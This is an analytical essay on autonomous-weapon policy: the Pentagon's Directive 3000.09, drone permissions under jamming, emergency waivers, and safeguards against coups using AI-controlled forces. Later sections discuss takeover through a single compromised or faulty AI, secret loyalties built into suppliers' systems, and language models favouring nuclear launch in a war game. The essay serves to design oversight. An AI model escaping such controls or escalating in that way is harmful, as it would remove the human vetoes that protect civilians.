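The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It was due by 3 September, so a newer version may have changed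 some of the rules.

The 2023 directive distinguishes locking on to a target from selecting one. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

A "specific target group" might be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Telling a searching drone to attack all T-72s therefore does not make the drone semi-autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considers this the new version's most significant clarification and says in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the older wording had caused considerable confusion.

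Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target, so a person does not have to approve every attack. The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, which leaves much to the officials who review each weapon.

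The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its attack within time, geographic and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unlimited in time and geography.

A weapon that loses its link can keep operating as long as it can stay within its limits. Once it can't, it has to stop, because it cannot get more input. Suppose a commander lets a drone search a square kilometre for 20 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after five. If the drone can still track the time and its position, it can search for the other 15 minutes. It should stop if jamming also disrupts its navigation so badly that it may have left the area.

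The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles would not select and attack anything that an authorized person had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits the sentence containing this requirement.

The omission probably matters less than it seems. A drone that switches to choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive normally requires senior officials to review any weapon with such a mode. However, the old sentence plainly stated what a semi-autonomous drone must not do after losing contact, whereas engineers must now work this out from the definitions.

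Some autonomous weapons do not need senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. In 2012 this exception covered weapons defending crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks. Scharre explains that people had to be located with the weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that requirement and also covers weapons defending uncrewed vehicles.

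If jamming cuts the link to a remote supervisor, the supervisor can no longer stop the weapon, even though the weapon's permissions have not changed. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and it lists jamming as a possible cause of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a weapon should not count as supervised if it keeps firing after jamming has cut off its only supervisor. The directive would be clearer if it stated this outright.

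### The waiver for urgent need

Directive 3000.09 has its own emergency bypass, which covers approving a weapon rather than firing it. An autonomous weapon that requires senior review needs approval from three officials before formal development and from three before it enters service, and any one of them can block it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

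The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in "cases of urgent military need" if one of those four officials asks. Scharre calls this an "escape clause". He points out that the 2012 directive listed the officials who could request a waiver with "and", but the 2023 version uses "or", so in theory they no longer all have to agree.

That one word changes how many people a waiver requires. If all three of the original officials had to request it, a waiver took four people, including the deputy secretary, while ordinary approval took three. In that case, the waiver could save time but was no easier to abuse than ordinary approval. Under the 2023 wording, the deputy secretary and one other official are enough.

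A waiver is still better protected than an emergency that one person can declare alone, because the deputy secretary has to agree with someone else and does not command the weapon in the field. But the directive does not define urgent need, and the official who requests the waiver may be the one who wants to buy the weapon. The clause also sets no end date and requires no later review, so a weapon introduced for one crisis could stay in service long after the crisis ends.

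The waiver removes the senior review, so senior officials no longer have to check that the weapon meets the separate requirements for testing, human judgement and ending an attack that cannot stay within its limits. Those requirements still apply. In the Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, a waiver explicitly could not remove the legal review. The 2023 clause lacks that exception, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews when the armed services acquire or modify such weapons.

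There is a good case for such a clause. If an enemy introduces a new kind of drone during a war, people could die while a weapon to counter it waits months for signatures. But urgency also gives engineers less time to test the weapon, which makes an independent check more useful. A waiver that expired after a few months unless the full group approved the weapon would address both concerns.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

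A weapon that correctly stops attacking when its information becomes unreliable may start again too soon. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examines this problem in an article for the Modern War Institute. Jamming cuts a loitering munition's link to its operator and its satellite navigation, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so its software withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the target becomes clear for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, a brief gap in the jamming may restart the attack.

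Oktenli proposes that permissions should shrink at once when the evidence for them fails, but return only after better evidence has built up. Engineers use a similar principle, called hysteresis, in thermostats. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because a single threshold at 20 would make it switch constantly. The proposal has four parts:

1. **Evidence for each action.** Designers specify what must be true before the weapon may navigate, track a target, recommend an attack or carry one out. Lawyers and military reviewers examine these conditions before the weapon enters service.
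2. **Different rules for losing and regaining permission.** A required condition that fails takes effect immediately. Recovery needs evidence that lasts, since one clear image should not cancel out 30 seconds of bad data.
3. **Permission tied to its evidence.** If the sensor picture, the target track, the estimated position or the software version changes before the weapon fires, the earlier permission no longer applies.
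4. **Tests of the recovery rule.** Testers jam and deceive the weapon and record its permissions throughout, to see whether they return too early or switch back and forth.

In Oktenli's proposal, recovery time can vary by weapon. A system defending against a mass of incoming missiles may have to recover within moments, while a loitering munition near civilians could wait for an operator. Recovery might depend on lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new approval from a person, or a combination of these.

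Suppose a sensor gives one reading per second, and 5% of its readings wrongly look normal while it is being deceived. If one normal reading restores permission, the chance of this happening within a minute is about 95%. If the software requires five normal readings in a row, the chance falls to about one in 60,000.

This calculation assumes that the errors are random, but an enemy can choose when to jam. If five seconds of good readings restore permission, the enemy can stop interfering for five seconds. Even if the readings during that pause are accurate, relying only on a longer wait lets the enemy control when the weapon regains permission. Independent confirmation or an operator's approval protects better against a deliberate opponent. The third part of the proposal also helps, because it prevents an old permission from applying to a new target.

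Oktenli considers the proposal compatible with Directive 3000.09, which already requires tests against enemies who adapt. A newer Pentagon manual also requires testers to examine how autonomous systems behave under electronic attack and when parts fail. Neither document explicitly requires testers to track the weapon's permissions over time. In a separate article, Oktenli calls for software that enforces such limits while a weapon is running and keeps a record. If the record survived the attack, an investigator could see which condition failed and why permission returned.

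### Whether jamming would create a sanctuary

If a weapon loses its permission to attack when it is jammed, an enemy could stay safe by jamming constantly. Oktenli answers that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon with full authority when its information is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The better response is to plan what the weapon can usefully do with fewer permissions. It might keep watching, keep tracking a target, move elsewhere or pass on data. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree, but need fresh outside confirmation to attack others.

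This reply works well when jamming makes the target harder to identify, but less well when jamming cuts only the link to the operator, because the drone's camera still shows a tank just as clearly. If the rules require the operator's approval, the drone cannot attack the tank, however good the picture is. The enemy does have a sanctuary from that drone's attacks, even if the drone keeps watching.

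Slow recovery can also make a sanctuary easier to maintain. If a drone needs 30 seconds of uninterrupted good evidence before it may attack again, an enemy who interferes for one second in every 30 can keep it from ever regaining permission. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can require fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and uses this to argue against quick recovery, but it is also a reason not to make recovery slower than necessary.

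When jamming protects an area from one kind of drone, commanders can still use drones with fibre-optic cables, send crewed aircraft or attack the jammer. Near civilians, losing a chance to attack is usually better than letting software choose a target from poor evidence. But a ship that stops defending itself when an enemy jams its sensors could be lost with everyone aboard, so its designers have good reason to accept more risk of a mistaken shot.

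### When lost contact widens authority

The opposite rule gives a drone more authority after it loses its link. A drone that needs an operator's approval while the link works might search for its own target once jamming cuts it off. Anyone who can cut the link can therefore widen the drone's authority without stealing a code or persuading an officer. The number of people who must go along with an attack, as counted in the first section, can then fall to zero.

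In unusual cases, an enemy might jam drones near a town to give them permission to attack, hoping they would kill civilians or hit the force that launched them. A group that wanted to break a ceasefire could do the same from a distance. An operator tired of asking for approval could switch off the transmitter and claim the enemy had jammed it. None of them could send the drone beyond the area and target types the commander had set before launch, so those limits are very important.

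A hill, a broken antenna or accidental jamming by friendly forces can also cut a link. Losing contact with a prime minister is rare enough to suggest that something terrible has happened, but jamming is so common in Ukraine that a small drone's lost link suggests very little. It is not evidence that a vehicle below the drone is a legitimate target.

Supporters of the wider authority can reasonably reply that losing the link changes the choice. While an operator is available, that person should choose the target. Once the link drops, the alternative to letting the drone choose may be to waste it and let an enemy gun keep firing. That is a real military loss, but the software is no better at recognising the gun than it was before. Because an enemy may decide when the link fails, a commander who accepts this risk should give the drone only the authority it could safely use at any point on its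 route.

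## Proposals for autonomous forces that keep several vetoes in an emergency

In the nuclear cases, emergency procedures still depended on people who could refuse. Eisenhower's commanders needed aircrews, a British captain needs a crew, and the officers in the Soviet reserve post could perhaps have decided to wait. If software takes over these jobs, an emergency procedure that requires only one person's approval may give that person control of the whole force.

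### What changes when machines replace soldiers

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, describes how an army breaks large orders into small ones. An order to take an island becomes separate orders to steer a ship, prepare the landing craft and attack particular targets. The people at each level normally obey, but they can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Torges sees this as a safeguard for the rare case in which someone higher up has gone wrong.

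Automation removes the people who share control over force. The US Air Force is pursuing a model in which one crewed aircraft directs several drones that replace human wingmen. A larger drone might then receive an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and divide the work among a swarm. Torges thinks software could replace one level of command after another until only the person at the top remained. A hacker, an official planning a coup or a faulty AI system could then take over the whole force through a single point.

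The levels of command may also become unnecessary. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast told the interviewer, Rodriguez, that armies have squads, platoons and battalions mainly because of the limits of human thinking. One commander could not give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, but software might be able to do so with 10,000 drones.

If a plainly illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Ten copies of one program would probably all give the same answer, so even if the program had the same 20% chance of refusing, the order would get through about 80% of the time. The actual difference would be smaller, because real officers influence one another and a commander can replace those who refuse.

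### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, each with a precedent in the control of nuclear weapons:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Method in an autonomous force | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Cryptographic checks and hardened communications | Codes that prove an order came from the president |
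| Containment | Capturing one commander or machine does not turn the whole force | Limits on how much each can reach, and no weakness common to all | A British captain can fire only one submarine's missiles |
| Soundness of command | Someone checks whether a genuine order is a proper one | Several approvals, or refusals on narrow grounds such as illegality | The conference call between Soviet leaders |

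Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control. But soundness restricts commanders, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it.

American nuclear history partly supports this, since the president must authenticate a launch order but needs no one else's approval. The Soviet Union, where several leaders probably had to agree to a launch, seems to be an exception. American generals also spent years resisting code locks, which protect the integrity of command. The locks strengthened the president's control but reduced the generals' freedom, so whether commanders welcome a safeguard depends on their place in the hierarchy. A head of state may be willing to limit what a general can do in an emergency.

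### What the coup report proposes

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar suggest rules for military AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a plotter would not need to control every drone.

Two proposals aim to keep any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Different officers could each command a small group, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates to use them all. Alternatively, a large group could fight as a single force but act only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes in its objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Small groups under separate officers can act without waiting for a committee, but they are harder to coordinate.

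The report's other proposals concern the weapons themselves. Developers should train the AI to obey the law, and before deployment independent teams should test it in a very wide range of situations. The military should buy from several suppliers that rely on different AI developers, in case one developer has built a secret loyalty into its systems. People should also have a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. More tentatively, the report suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection.

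Forethought's coup report warns that a war or the threat of one could lead a government to deploy such weapons before the safeguards were ready. Someone could also use an emergency to get around safeguards already in place, so the emergency procedure needs its own rules. The earlier cases suggest seven, each with drawbacks.

### Who can stop the force and who can declare an emergency

Suppose a state has 1,000 armed drones, and five of seven officials must agree before anyone can use them. The state could also let any one official halt the drones, because a mistaken halt is usually easier to correct than a mistaken attack.

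The drawback is that one traitor, one frightened official or one person with a stolen key can disarm the state. If each of the seven officials has an independent 5% chance of wrongly halting the force, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will. A lone official's halt could therefore lapse after ten minutes unless two others supported it. Three officials can already block a release by withholding their approval, so letting three sustain a halt would give them little new power. Drones that are shooting down incoming missiles would have to be exempt from these halts, because even ten minutes is too long to leave a city undefended.

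An off-switch for the whole force creates a similar danger, because an enemy who stole its code could ground all 1,000 drones. An Air Force general once had a comparable fear that saboteurs would use code locks to disable the Minuteman missiles. Giving each group of drones its own code would limit the damage, but officials would then have to send more messages to stop the whole force, possibly while an enemy was jamming the signals.

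The next rule requires someone other than the commander who gains power to declare the emergency. By the count in the first section, this raises the number of people needed for abuse from one to two. It also adds a person whom an attack might kill or cut off. The state can authorize several people to make the declaration, but each extra person gives a plotter another potential accomplice.

Requiring two people provides little protection if the commander and the person declaring the emergency rely on the same AI system to tell them what is happening, because both could accept the same bad advice. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) argues that having a "human in the loop" does not remove the dangers of AI-enabled weapons. Many leading language models quickly favoured launching warheads in a nuclear war game at King's College London, according to *The hypothetical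 nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The person declaring the emergency should have a separate source of information, such as a radar crew outside the commander's control.

### What the emergency authority covers

A commander acting alone should be able only to defend a set area. Feaver and Geers found the case for predelegation strongest for defensive nuclear weapons, and the same reasoning applies to drones that protect a base or a city. The drawback is that an enemy can fire from just outside the area and remain safe until the officials authorize a counterattack.

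A boundary does not prevent a coup, however, because the capital may be the place that most needs defending, and a commander with permission to defend it would have armed drones above the parliament. The force therefore also needs limits on what it can attack. Interceptors that can attack only missiles and uncrewed aircraft are much less useful to a plotter than drones that can attack people and vehicles. The coup report's ban on firing at citizens would also help, but software may not be able to tell a citizen from a foreign soldier in civilian clothes.

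The emergency authority should also cover only part of the force. This applies Torges's containment to a commander who may be a traitor, may have lost the controls to a hacker, or may be wrong. But suppose the limit is 50 drones and an enemy attacks with 200. If each of the 50 can intercept one attacker with an 80% chance of success, they will stop about 40, and about 160 will get through. With the whole force, the defenders could have assigned several drones to each attacker.

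A state can reduce this drawback by setting a generous limit for interceptors and a much lower one for drones that attack targets on the ground. This works only if the two types differ in their hardware. If a software update can turn an interceptor into an attack drone, a plotter may be able to install that update.

Limits on each commander do not protect against a fault in software that all the drones share. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk, though it complicates training and repairs, and the drones may not work together as well.

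### How the authority ends

Emergency authority should expire unless a quorum renews it. This would prevent the person who holds the power from extending it alone, as an American president can do with a national emergency. But an attack may leave too few officials reachable to renew it.

Renewal could require approval from three of the seven officials instead of five, because it covers fewer drones than releasing the whole force. This follows the coup report's suggestion that larger decisions should need more approvals. But a low number lets a small faction prolong an emergency, so each renewal should cover only the same drones.

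The drones also need a reliable clock. Many machines take the time from navigation satellites, and an enemy or a disloyal commander who faked those signals might be able to make a 30-minute period last much longer. An independent clock on each drone would make this harder.

A drone's authority should narrow when it loses contact with its commander and, as Oktenli proposes, return only after better evidence builds up. A commander who loses contact with the government should be treated differently. That loss may be a reason to let the commander use a few drones in an emergency, but a drone that has lost contact with the commander has no person left to correct its mistakes. Under any rule that restricts drones when they lose contact, an enemy may be able to protect itself by jamming them.

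The last rule is that someone outside the commander's chain reviews every use of the emergency authority. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recommends decision logs that auditors can check. Norwegian hospitals collected such logs but had far too many entries to read. A drone commander should use emergency authority rarely enough for reviewers to examine each case. Reviewers should also examine false alarms and occasions when the commander asked for a declaration and did not get one.

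Reviewing an attack afterward cannot undo it, and a commander who fears review may hesitate when the danger is real. Review can still limit further abuse if commanders get no new emergency authority until reviewers have examined the last use. In a long war, though, reviewers might fall behind and leave honest commanders without authority they need.

### One commander and 1,000 drones

An unlimited emergency route lets one commander bypass the 5-of-7 rule and control all 1,000 drones. Limiting the route to 50 drones, one area and 30 minutes reduces that to 5% of the force per activation.

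That limit fails if the commander can repeat the activation freely. Twenty simultaneous activations would release all 1,000 drones. If the system allows only one activation at a time and the drones destroy themselves when they attack, 20 in a row would use up the force in ten hours. If the drones return and can fly again, the commander could keep 50 in the air indefinitely.

| Emergency route | People an abuser needs | Drones they can use |
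|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,000 |
| One commander, no limits | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 drones for 30 minutes, any number of activations | 1 | 1,000, all at once or over ten hours |
| The same, but only two activations in total | 1 | 100 |
| The same, with a separate person declaring the emergency | 2 | 100 |

The cap has to work even when the commander cannot reach the officials. In peacetime, any five officials could sign two authorizations for the commander, each naming 50 specific drones, an area and a duration. The drones would check the signatures and accept each authorization only once, and only after a second person had signed a declaration of emergency. The commander could not get a third authorization until a quorum signed it.

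The officials would also have to limit the total number of drones they authorize. If ten commanders held two authorizations each, together they would cover the whole force. Ten disloyal commanders might be harder to find than five disloyal officials, but a hacker could steal all 20 authorizations if they were stored on one shared computer. Storing them separately would help, and issuing only eight would limit the total to 400 drones.

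Even 50 drones could kill many people, and 100 over a capital might be enough for a coup if the rest of the armed forces stayed out. The limits on area and targets protect against that kind of abuse better than the percentage limit does.

### Decapitation, speed and deterrence

The most serious military objection is that the force would be vulnerable to decapitation. Under these rules, if an attack kills three of the seven officials, nobody can authorize the use of the remaining 900 drones, so an enemy might find it worthwhile to kill the officials and invade. Iran's provincial commands kept firing after their leaders died because they already had much wider authority than these rules would give.

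A recovery quorum could answer part of this objection. For instance, after six hours without contact from the officials, any four of ten regional commanders could release another 300 drones. The delay would give surviving officials time to object, but it would also give an invader six hours before the extra drones were released. A state that expects a surprise invasion could reasonably choose a shorter delay and a larger initial allowance of drones than one that mainly fears its own generals.

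People can reduce the problem of speed by deciding beforehand what interceptors may attack, where and for how long, instead of approving every shot. Annett and Giordano similarly suggest more autonomy for urgent operations, with safeguards and compulsory human decisions at defined points of escalation. But a commander who wants more autonomy can describe almost anything as urgent. Allowing autonomy only for a particular task, such as stopping missiles, leaves less room for this than a general exception for lack of time.

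Restrictions could also weaken deterrence. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective. Vetoes could reduce that effect if it depends on making retaliation look more certain. A state could disclose that its commanders have some emergency authority but keep the numbers secret, much as Britain acknowledges its letters of last resort but keeps their contents secret. The objection applies mainly to forces meant for retaliation. Interceptors deter by making an attack less likely to succeed, and a separate limit for them would preserve most of that effect.

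### Leaders who will not bind themselves

Torges's point about incentives is harder to answer. A president may gladly limit what a general can do alone but reject a rule requiring five of seven officials to approve the president's own order. The coup report suggests that powerful people might support such rules because nobody knows who will one day be in a position to seize power. But a sitting president knows who holds the office now. The report also argues, more practically, that people who share authority will resist losing it and that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

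It also suggests that contracts might help, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has since tested that idea. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from emails released in court that the real disagreement was over who decides how the military uses AI.

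In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025, but a defense official told the Washington Post that it took place in January.

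According to people familiar with the administration's view, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

If the officials' account is right, Anthropic wanted a veto, and the military would have had to reach the company within minutes during an attack. Any quorum has this weakness. If the company's account is right, it had offered a standing exception for missile defence, and the military would not have needed to call anyone. In either case, the missile example is a good argument for allowing missile defence, but it has no bearing on surveillance and little on autonomous weapons used for attack.

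The Pentagon objected more broadly to such exceptions. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Nobody can list every legitimate use in advance, and a commander who discovers a gap during a battle cannot renegotiate the contract. Michael also argued that the government should have the final say, rather than companies run by unelected executives. Amodei replied that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI made possible.

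The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", according to CNN, as quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

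The appeals court ruled against Anthropic two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought Anthropic could change Claude so that the military could not use it, and that the company's good intentions did not matter legally. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

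The dispute suggests that contracts may not be a lasting check. The Pentagon did not need to rewrite Anthropic's terms, because it could turn to other suppliers. Officials said that by February other leading AI companies had accepted the "all lawful purposes" policy for unclassified work. The coup report's proposals conflict here, because buying from several suppliers protects a military against a secret loyalty in one company's systems but also makes any one company's limits easier to escape.

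A law that applied to every supplier and to the military itself would avoid that problem. Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving a defense secretary and a company to negotiate them. Congress could write the missile-defense exception in advance and decide who may declare that it applies. But the president, whom the bill would be meant to restrain, could veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.
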